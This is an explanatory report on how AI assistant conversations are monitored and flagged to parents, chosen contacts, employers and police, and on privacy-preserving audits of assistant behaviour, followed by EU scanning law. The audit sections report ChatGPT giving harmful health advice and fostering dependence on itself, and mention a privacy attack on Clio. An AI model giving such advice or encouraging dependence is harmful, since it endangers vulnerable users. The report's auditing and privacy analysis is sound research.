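OpenAI's alerts go to parents with linked accounts. They cover self-harm, possible disordered eating, and account deactivations over violence. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the alert briefly describes the concern and lists sources of support. It doesn't quote the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply the transcript. When OpenAI launched these alerts in September 2025, it expected them to arrive within hours, and parents could ask for the times of the conversations, according to a WIRED article reposted as Awesome Capital's *For 2nd time in a month, OpenAI rolls out parental controls* (2025). OpenAI may also contact the police if its reviewers think a teenager is in danger and cannot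 reach the parents.

The alerts about violence are cruder. In OpenAI's example, the parent first receives an "important update" about the account and can then open a message explaining that OpenAI has deactivated it under its rules on acts of violence (Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). OpenAI does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger (*Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, 2025). It promises that trained reviewers will check concerns about self-harm and eating before it alerts a parent, but says only that the process for deactivated accounts may differ.

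In July, Meta (2026) began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools about some of their teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. A dedicated AI system finds these conversations, and staff review each one. If the reviewers cannot tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent. OpenAI also prefers an occasional false alarm to staying silent.

A parent can do things that no software can, such as sitting with a child through the night or locking away medicines. That is a strong argument for alerts, but neither company's announcement includes figures on how many alerts were correct or what happened afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from American schools that use Gaggle, a program that checks what students write on school accounts. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues,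 including over 200 caused by homework, according to Fortune (2025).

A local monitor could alert a parent immediately without a stranger reading the conversation, but there would be no reviewer to catch its mistakes. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging a given teenager each week, and the errors were independent, about 5% of teenagers would be wrongly flagged within a year. Some families would laugh about the false alarm, but others would confiscate the phone, and the teenager would learn not to tell the assistant about feeling sad.

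Leaving the transcript out of an alert only partly protects the child. Newsday reports that when schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle, an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family, according to an LGBTQ advocate. A frightened parent will ask what is wrong, and the answer may be something the child needs to keep private. Teenagers can unlink their ChatGPT accounts from a parent's at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent when they do, which could start a confrontation if the parent is controlling.

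Who receives a flag should depend on the user's age. A parent who sets up a tablet for an eight-year-old can reasonably expect to be told if the child talks about suicide. It would be better to let a sixteen-year-old choose an adult in advance, perhaps an aunt or a school counsellor. The phone could also draft a short message for the teenager to check and send, so that they decide how to begin the conversation.

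### A contact the user has chosen

In October 2014 the Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in emotional distress, launched a program that let anyone sign up to monitor another person's Twitter account. It emailed the subscriber if the account's owner used phrases that suggested they were struggling. The program did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity suspended it after nine days. People from the mental health community, whom the program was meant to help, were among those who objected. Samaritans says the concerns included that people would start to censor themselves and that bullies could sign up as easily as friends.

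OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out on 7 May 2026, requires consent from both sides. An adult user can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If OpenAI's software then detects what may be a serious risk of suicide, the process runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves, and suggests ways to begin.
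2. A small team of trained staff reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
3. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice, without any of the conversation.

The sample notice in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and warns that the software can misread a conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks the contact to check in and listen, and to call emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. It adds that the contact is not solely responsible for keeping the user safe.

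Telling the user first is the best part of this design. OpenAI says it will not send the conversation for this kind of review unless the user has received the message. But it describes no way for the user to stop the review at that point, so someone willing to let their sister know they are in trouble must also accept that strangers will read why. A local monitor could avoid this by showing the user the exact notice and sending it when they tap a button.

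OpenAI supports the feature with expert advice that social connection protects people against suicide. This makes it plausible that a call from a friend would help, but it isn't evidence that a notice from a company leads friends to make helpful calls. OpenAI could learn a lot by asking contacts and users afterwards, if they agreed to answer.

A trusted contact could also abuse the Trusted Contact feature. EFF warned in 2021 that a controlling partner could force an adult to use a child's account so that Apple's notices would reach the partner. Such a partner could just as easily insist on being the user's trusted contact. The notice would reveal only that the user had talked about suicide, but the partner might use that in a custody dispute, or to persuade relatives that nobody should believe the user. The user can remove the partner in the settings, but according to OpenAI's help page,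 people are notified when they are removed, so the partner might find out.

A safer version would let users remove a contact without that person being told. Some well-meaning contacts would then wrongly believe they would still hear about a crisis, but that seems an acceptable drawback. The one-day delay on settings changes suggested earlier would do no harm when a user switches off the warnings, but it should not apply to removing a contact, because it could trap someone who was trying to escape from that person.

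### Employers

Employers already use local monitoring. They can install software on work computers that looks for customer records, passwords or source code in the text staff paste into an AI tool. The software can warn the employee, block the paste or alert an administrator, sometimes with a copy of the text.

Checking for confidential data in what employees send to an assistant can prevent real damage, and such data is easier to define than a threat or a suicidal remark. For example, a card number has a fixed length and a check digit, so software can recognise one quite reliably. Warning the employee before they send the text is often enough, because someone who has pasted a customer list by mistake will want to remove it.

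Sending flags to an employer becomes a problem when the software also looks for personal information about the employee. People use work computers to ask about depression, pregnancy, union membership and other jobs. An alert about any of these gives the employer information it could use against them. Employees also have little choice about agreeing to monitoring in their contracts, because refusing may mean losing the job.

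In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an employee whose company dismissed him after monitoring private messages he sent from a work chat account. The court ruled that Romania's courts had not properly protected his private life, partly because they had not determined whether the company warned him about the monitoring beforehand. By that standard, an employer that monitors AI assistant conversations should at least tell staff what the software checks and who sees the results.

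Employers are also poor recipients for flags about a crisis. Employees would rarely choose to tell a manager about suicidal thoughts, and a mistaken flag could affect a promotion without the employee learning why. OpenAI does not offer Trusted Contact in its shared business workspaces. If a local monitor on a work computer detects a crisis, it should show the employee a helpline and not notify the employer.

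### The provider, a clearing house or the police

For institutions, a great deal depends on whether the flag comes with the conversation.

| Recipient | Flag with only a category | Flag with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Can restrict the account, but cannot judge whether the flag was right | Can review the case and hear an appeal, but now holds text that a court can demand |
| NCMEC | Can do very little, because it has no image or message to examine | Can examine the material and send it to the right police force |
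| Police | Can question the user, but may not know whom to protect | Can look for the person under threat and seek a warrant |
| Emergency services | Can check on someone if they also have a name and address | Can judge better how urgent the danger is |

A provider that receives only categories can count them, which might reveal that an update has doubled the number of flags. It should not close accounts based on categories alone, because the user would have no way to prove the software wrong. The provider needs the text to investigate faults in the assistant's own replies, and the simplest solution is to let the user send it. Apple does something similar with Communication Safety. If the software detects nudity in an iMessage or FaceTime call, the child can report the sender. Apple receives the picture only if the child makes a report, which Apple may forward to the police.

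Of these institutions, emergency services can do the most without seeing the conversation. Meta says that last year it alerted them more than 19,000 times about people whose posts on Facebook or Instagram suggested a credible risk of suicide. It is now building similar alerts for adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. Meta doesn't say how many of the 19,000 people were in danger, or how many the responders reached in time. The alerts could not currently cover Meta's Incognito Chat, because Meta cannot read those conversations or easily tell whose they are. To send an ambulance, the system would have to reveal who the user is and something about the conversation.

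A mistaken visit can do lasting harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told the reporters on the school monitoring story that many children who go through an involuntary psychiatric examination remember it as traumatic and damaging. Adults may feel the same about finding police officers at the door after a private conversation. A monitor that alerts emergency services automatically would therefore need far higher precision than one that alerts a friend.

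Sending only a short extract of the conversation with a flag keeps most of the user's words private, but it may leave out the message in which they explained that they were writing a thriller. Sending the full conversation is fairer to someone the monitor has flagged by mistake, but it also exposes everything else they talked about, such as an affair or an illness. If a flag has to go to the police, they should probably receive the whole exchange, including the assistant's replies, which makes it even more important to send very few flags.

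### Warning first, sending later

A local monitor could combine these recipients by responding in stages, starting with a warning on the screen. If the danger continued, it could offer to contact someone, showing the user the message and the recipient's name. It would send a message without asking again only if a threshold had been crossed. Instagram uses a threshold of this kind, alerting supervising parents only when a teenager searches repeatedly for terms linked to suicide or self-harm (PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* (2026)).

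Suppose a man who lives alone has told the assistant on several evenings that he wants to die. The phone first shows him a crisis line. If he continues, it offers to message his sister. Many people in his position would probably say no, but those who say yes very likely need help, because users know whether they meant what they wrote.

Asking for consent could make the messages much more accurate. In the earlier figures for one billion users, the monitor correctly flagged 1.35 million for suicidal intent and wrongly flagged about a million. Suppose that one in ten of those in danger accepts the phone's offer to send a message, and one in 1,000 of those wrongly flagged does so by accident. The phones would then send 135,000 correct messages and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so more than 99% would be correct, compared with 57% without consent. These acceptance rates are invented, and nine in ten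 of the flagged people in danger would still send nothing.

The man can reduce that gap by deciding in advance. In a better week, he could set his phone to message his sister after three flagged conversations within seven days, even if he dismisses the offer at the time. This is not a surveillance channel, because he chose both the recipient and the rule. The three flags might still be a mistake, particularly if he is writing a play about suicide, but then his sister would just call him unnecessarily. She can also do much of what a company reviewer does, and because she knows him, she can tell if he sounds worse than usual and call an ambulance.

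The staged approach works much less well for the man who wrote that on Monday his manager would pay for ruining his life. A warning might make him stop and think, and he might agree to talk to a friend. But if he does intend to attack his manager, he will refuse every offer to contact anyone and won't have set up an automatic message beforehand. The warning would also give him a reason to switch to a different app.

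Automatic reporting would not solve this. The man may mention the plan only once and never reach a threshold of three flags. Reporting at the first flag could produce more than a hundred wrong reports for every correct one, as in the earlier example. Warning the manager directly would be no better, because if the man was only venting, he would probably lose his job over a remark to an AI assistant.

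In the Palm Beach County case, a monitor that only warned the man, without alerting the police, would have left his ex-girlfriend unprotected unless she or someone else went to the police. Protecting her would have required the phone to send his conversation to someone without his consent, and the same software would do this to any other user it flagged by mistake.

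## Can an auditor learn how an assistant behaves without reading anyone's conversations?

To protect the woman in Palm Beach County, somebody had to learn who the man was and what he had written. An auditor studying the assistant doesn't need to identify anyone. The auditor needs only the rates at which the assistant gives dangerous advice, agrees with a delusion or fails to direct a suicidal person to help, and whether the latest update raised those rates.

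Even a total can reveal someone's identity, however. Suppose an employer's dashboard shows that the assistant mishandled 41 employees' conversations about self-harm, and the number rises to 42 just after a new employee starts. Colleagues could easily guess who the 42nd person is.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits such guesses by adding random noise to published results. *Local Differential Privacy* (2019), a tutorial, gives the standard definition. Take any two data sets, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that differ in only one person's entry. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

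Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's entry can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the entry as with the other. If a colleague thought there was a 1% chance that the new employee had such a conversation, the published number could raise that to 2.7% at most. If the colleague started at 50%, it could rise to 73% at most.

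For a simple count, a trusted aggregator collects the true answers, totals them and adds random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution. The typical error is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, whether the count covers a thousand people or a billion. If there were 100 dangerous replies, an auditor might see a count of 99 or 102.

Each further question about the same conversations weakens the privacy guarantee. If two analyses each have a parameter of ε, their combined parameter is 2ε (Knop and Liu, 2025, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*). An auditor who wants to ask 50 questions and keep the total at 1 must therefore limit each one to 0.02, which raises the typical error from 1.4 to about 71.

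### If nobody may see the true answers

The trusted aggregator still learns everyone's answers, but randomised response avoids this. Warner introduced it in 1965 so that people could answer embarrassing survey questions honestly, according to *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022).

Suppose a monitor on each of a million phones records whether the assistant gave its user a dangerous reply this week. At ε = 1, each phone reports the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" from any one phone is therefore weak evidence about its user.

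If there were no dangerous replies at all, the auditor would still expect about 268,941 phones to report "yes". A hundred true cases would raise that number by only 46, while chance alone typically moves it by 443. To estimate the true count, the auditor subtracts the expected false answers and divides by 0.462, the difference between the two probabilities. This also magnifies the error:

√(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 960

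The 100 true cases cannot be detected. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) explains that the error of a count generally stays constant with a trusted aggregator but grows with the square root of the number of people when each person randomises their own answer.

A larger population makes common failures easier to detect, because the number of cases grows faster than the error. With 100 million phones, the error is about 9,600. A failure that affects one user in 1,000 produces 100,000 cases, about ten times the error, but one that affects one user in 10,000 produces only 10,000, about the same as the error.

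Secure aggregation can recover the lost accuracy. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its answer and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers the server receives look meaningless, but the random parts cancel when it adds them together. Each phone also contributes a small share of the noise, so the total contains about as much noise as a trusted aggregator would have added. *Infinitely Divisible Noise* describes how this gives the accuracy of a trusted aggregator without the need to trust one, although the privacy guarantee now depends on the cryptography.

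With noise this small, the monitor's own mistakes matter more. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and one conversation per phone, a million phones will report about 1,000 false cases alongside the 100 real ones. An auditor who knows the monitor's detection rate (*d*) and false positive rate (*f*) can correct for this:

True rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

But when failures are rare, a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the corrected estimate. If the detection rate is 90% and the auditor assumes a false positive rate of 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, the auditor will estimate about 211 cases instead of 100. Measuring the false positive rate that precisely requires someone to read a large set of conversations.

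### Google's "provably private insights"

On 30 October 2025 Google announced a system that produces noisy counts from text that its staff cannot read. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. A white paper with a similar title, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), gives the technical details. The system works as follows:

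1. **Selection.** The phone chooses some transcripts, but only if the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy parameters and how many times it may count towards a result. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software that will hold the keys.
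3. **Release of keys.** The key software runs in an enclave. It gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy names, which also run in enclaves.
4. **Labelling.** Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, reads each transcript and assigns it to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.
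5. **Counting.** Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise. Google receives only the resulting histogram, with ε = 1 in its published example.

Even the settings of such a calculation can leak information. The system limits how many categories one upload may count towards, and it sets the limit from the data, at roughly the 83rd-lowest value out of every 100. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes Alice's encrypted upload with 82 fakes that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. The 83rd value is then Alice's, so the limit reveals whether she also belongs to a second, embarrassing category. The system therefore also adds noise when it chooses the limit.

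The model in the enclave can also grade another AI's work. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest using it to check the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. An auditor could use the same method to check whether an assistant had encouraged someone to stop taking their medicine, though Google does not describe such an audit.

Such an auditor would need to check what the guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage call it "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues write that it protects a single upload. The two descriptions agree only if each user uploads once. If someone's phone sent ten transcripts, that person's ε could reach 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. Google plans to let the system group uploads by person and by week.

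The access policy also fixes the noise but not the instructions given to the model. Developers can change those instructions as often as they like, because the noise protects individuals whatever the model counts. This lets an auditor switch to a better question, but someone could also have the model count users who talk about joining a strike, and the policy attached to the upload would look the same.

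Enclaves have weaknesses too. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as the length of the encrypted data or the timing of the programs. They also assume that the chip maker and the provider don't conspire.

Scale is another problem. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production systems still run only on ordinary processors with the four-billion-parameter model, and handle up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. That is plenty for sorting reminders from meetings, but judging an assistant's replies is harder. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, small models did much worse than large ones at a task of this kind.

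### Protecting the data if the enclave fails

In May 2026 Google added a cryptographic layer, so that someone who broke into an enclave would not find readable data from individual phones. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which each phone encrypts a number and sends it in a single message. Google's earlier versions needed phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited their use.

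The server adds up the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold pieces of information that help decrypt the total, which already has noise mixed in, but that can't be used to decrypt any one phone's number. All of this also runs inside an attested enclave.

Google plans to use the method for SafetyCore, the Android service behind features that detect unwanted content on the phone. Developers want to know how often its classifiers are right without seeing the content that triggered them. A company loses this feedback when it moves a monitor onto people's phones, so the method matters for any local monitor. For example, a sudden rise in dismissed warnings after an update could indicate a fault, although users also dismiss correct warnings.

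The system can only combine numbers, so each phone has to score its own conversations first. An auditor therefore has to choose between a small model on the phone, which keeps the text on the device, and a potentially larger model in an enclave, which has to decrypt the text to process it.

### Clio and Google's chatbot framework

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which analyses conversations already on the company's servers. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a description of each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

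Running Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it sorted 94% into the right topic category.

An auditor can use Clio to check both assistants and safety monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a model's separate rating of how worrying each group of conversations was. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

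Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is hard to apply to its free-text output. It relies instead on several imperfect filters working together. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that recovered private medical facts from a local copy of Clio in up to 65% of test cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against its live system.

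Google's alternative is Urania, a framework by Knop and Liu. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, extracts up to five keywords from each conversation, and adds noise to the keyword counts for each group. A language model then summarizes each group using only its common keywords. The model has no access to the conversations at this stage, so it could not reveal what any one of them contained even if it ignored its instructions.

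Knop and Liu tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio. The gap is small, and the imitation lacked Clio's privacy filters, so the test provides little evidence about Clio itself. Urania's proof is a stronger argument for it than this test. However, stricter privacy settings made Urania cover fewer topics. Rare failures would probably be the first thing an auditor missed, because they don't produce common keywords.

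The table compares the four systems.

| | Who can read the text | What protects individuals in the results | What the analyst receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Anthropic holds it, but analysts using Clio for research see only results | Filters and minimum group sizes | Descriptions of groups, with their sizes |
| Urania | Whoever runs it holds the text | Differential privacy for each conversation | Summaries based on common keywords |
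| Provably private insights | Nobody, unless the enclave fails | Differential privacy for each upload | Noisy counts by category |
| Zero-trust aggregation | Only the user, because the text stays on the phone | Encryption, an enclave and added noise | Noisy totals |

Urania's guarantee covers only what it publishes, not the conversations stored underneath.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

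A provider that audits itself can avoid awkward questions. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the researchers saw only grouped results and are allowed to publish findings that embarrass the company. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them.

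The pilot also exposed a serious difficulty, which is that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and nobody can read the conversations to check. The groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

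Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. A model asked what the assistant did wrong in each conversation will find something wrong in every one, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The company recommends letting the model answer "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to estimate rates. It also notes that the accuracy figures in the original Clio paper apply to topics, not to judgements about the assistant's behaviour or the user's feelings. An auditor needs those judgements, so this gap is a bigger obstacle than the privacy noise.

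The outsiders also had to trust Anthropic to draw a fair sample and run the analysis as agreed. An enclave could prove which program had produced the results, but not that the provider had given it all the relevant conversations.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can supply conversations for an audit, because ChatGPT and some other assistants let them download their history. Ideally, a model on the user's own device would analyse the history, the user would look at the results, and only the results would go to the auditor.

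Existing studies each do part of this. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, exported and edited their conversations on their own computers, but then uploaded the text. For *AI-Wrapped* (2026), Fang, Karny and colleagues analyzed 48,495 conversations from 82 people and kept only the results. However, they sent the text to OpenAI for analysis, after removing names and other identifying details and under an agreement that OpenAI would not keep it.

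People who donate their chats aren't typical users. In the Character.AI study, 237 people donated. People who had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single were more likely to donate, while those with higher well-being were less likely. An audit based on such donors could overstate how often the assistant deals with unhappy people, so the researchers adjusted their results statistically, but this can correct only for differences they measured. Fang and colleagues' participants were mostly young, male and educated, and some worried about being judged even though the researchers would not keep their text.

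Some evidence suggests the bias can be small. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share records of their paid survey work too. The 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who refused. But everyone in that comparison had already donated their chats, so it is weak evidence about people who never would.

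In the most informative audit of this kind, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. A language model then rated ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 health conversations, and gave about one in five a high-risk rating.

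One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. Nearly half contained wrong or harmful advice, and in a similar share ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional. In a quarter, it encouraged unhealthy behaviour or dependence on itself, sometimes during a mental health crisis. The researcher did not check for dangerous replies that the rating model had missed, and neither the researcher nor the rating model was making clinical judgements. The study could still use the ratings to compare versions of ChatGPT, and the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in India and Nigeria. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the ChatGPT version from changes over time.

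Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also rated some conversations again after giving the model a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. About a quarter of those first rated safe were then rated high-risk. For example, advice to fast or lift heavy weights may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer or an operation months ago. An audit that labels one upload at a time would miss these failures, but a phone that kept the user's history could detect them. The researchers suggest that such profiles could stay on the device.

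An auditor can also use donated conversations to measure how often a private monitor is wrong. Volunteers would let people read and label their chats, and the auditor would use the resulting error rates to correct the noisy totals from everyone else. The correction would be unreliable for rare failures and for groups that seldom volunteer.

### The single grave case

Differential privacy hides each individual's data, so it also hides a single conversation in which the assistant talked someone into suicide. Suppose an auditor wants an alarm that sounds 90% of the time when exactly one such conversation exists, and so stays silent 10% of the time. At ε = 1, the alarm can stay silent at most 2.7 times as often, or 27% of the time, when there is no such conversation. It must therefore sound at least 73% of the time when nothing has happened, which makes it useless. Better engineering cannot change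 this without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Clio has the same limitation for a simpler reason. It discards small groups of conversations, so it cannot find "a single example of extreme misuse", as Tamkin and colleagues write. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts.

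Because anonymous totals miss such cases, an auditor would still need the reports that users choose to send.

### When a total exposes a group

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one person but does not hide facts about a group. If a school learned that about 40 of its 300 pupils had discussed self-harm with an assistant, adding noise of 1.4 to the count would protect each pupil's answer but not the school's reputation. Parents might also treat every pupil there differently.

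Anthropic's privacy rules for outside research cover part of this problem. They treat results as harmful if they reveal something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one religious congregation, but not if they reveal a pattern among millions of users. A misleading pattern can still harm a large group, particularly one that people are already prejudiced against.

Fang and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. Their software flagged 91.7% of the women for relying too much on AI, compared with 73.2% of all participants. But the study included only 24 women, and the researchers had told the model to be "slightly ruthless" and to list three "red flags" for every participant, whether or not it found a problem. Fang and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory, but a headline could leave that out.

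An auditor can reduce the risk by asking about the assistant's conduct instead of the user's character. In Nigeria, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's model rated 27.7% of women's health conversations high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Those figures measure ChatGPT's replies, so OpenAI can act on them. If an auditor counted how many women were anxious or dependent, other people would mostly use the result to make claims about women.

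## What does the law require, and what does it forbid?

Legislators wrote most scanning laws for services that carry messages between people, and these laws fit AI assistants poorly. As of early December 2026, the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada do not require companies to check AI conversations on the user's device. But their laws affect what a local monitor may send, whether the provider must act on a flag, and whether the police can read flags that stay on the device.

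### Europe's rules on scanning messages

Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of phone calls, has also covered messaging apps and webmail. Companies therefore needed an exemption to scan private messages for child abuse material, and the EU passed a temporary one in 2021. Talks on extending it broke down on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April, and companies had no replacement until late July.

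The new exemption is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which runs until April 2028. It lets companies scan but doesn't require them to. Those that do must meet several conditions:

- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Only matches with known material can go out without this check.
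- Software that scans text may look for patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to work out the substance of what people are saying.
- The company must tell users about the scanning, let them complain, and publish its false positive figures every year.
- It must delete data about suspected cases within 12 months.

Companies cannot use the exemption for client-side scanning of encrypted messages, because it excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". "Will be" covers messages that software on the phone checks before encrypting them, and "has been" covers messages it checks after decryption.

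Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. In November 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, settled on voluntary scanning instead. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called the Council's position "a Trojan Horse" that would make mass scanning permanent.

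Parliament wants compulsory searches, but only of particular users and with a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). It would also limit these searches to known material. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). By the end of June, the negotiators had compromised on almost everything except detection (Tar, 2026, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*).

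They had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that agreement now looks uncertain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked document in which Ireland, the current chair of the Council, proposes to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would not force any company to scan phones, but a company that wanted to revive something like Apple's plan for messages would have one less legal obstacle. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, stay in force.

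### Do these rules cover an AI assistant?

The temporary exemption covers services that let people exchange information with other people they choose. A ChatGPT conversation involves only one person, so the exemption almost certainly doesn't cover ChatGPT.

This leaves AI providers with fewer restrictions than messaging companies. The confidentiality rule protects messages from outsiders, but an assistant's user is writing to its provider, so the provider doesn't need an exemption to scan what it receives. It must still follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, which requires a lawful reason for processing personal data. But unlike a messaging company that scans under the exemption, it doesn't have to publish error rates or have a person confirm new images and suspected grooming before reporting them.

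The permanent law could reach further. The Commission's 2022 proposal also covered hosting services, which store information for their users, and an assistant that saves chat histories might count as one. It is also unclear whether such an assistant is a host under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots raise risks as EU urged to enforce DSA rules* reports that the Act primarily covers generative AI built into other services. Article 18 requires hosts to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If ChatGPT counted as a host, OpenAI would have a legal duty in Europe to report some of the threats it now reports under its own policy.

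Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the reason for Europe's cookie banners, is more directly relevant to a local monitor. It forbids companies from accessing information on someone's device without consent, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines that software that processes data on the device and sends the result back over the network also counts as accessing it. On that reading, a provider would normally need the user's consent to receive a flag, even if the flag included none of the conversation's text. A warning that never leaves the device is much less of a problem. The temporary exemption would not help the provider, because it covers only Articles 5(1) and 6(1).

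### Necessity, proportionality and *Podchasov*

A European government that wanted to make monitoring compulsory would also have to satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law that limits the right to privacy must state the limit clearly, leave the core of the right intact and pursue a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm. According to the preamble to the temporary exemption, even voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of every user of the service, including those whose messages match nothing.

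Preventing murder or child abuse is clearly a legitimate aim. Necessity would be harder to prove for a monitor that reports people in despair, because an on-screen warning might help them just as much. Proportionality would be hardest to prove for a monitor that looks for planned attacks, because in the earlier example such a monitor wrongly flagged about a million people to find 9,000.

The argument that supporters of scanning make for matching known images, that it reveals nothing about anyone else's pictures, doesn't extend to software that interprets text. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, would allow only judge-ordered searches of named suspects for known material. Reuter quotes his view that making indiscriminate mass surveillance voluntary for companies does not make it compatible with the rule of law. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight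 Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test to encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over information to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user not among the six, challenged the order and lost in the Russian courts.

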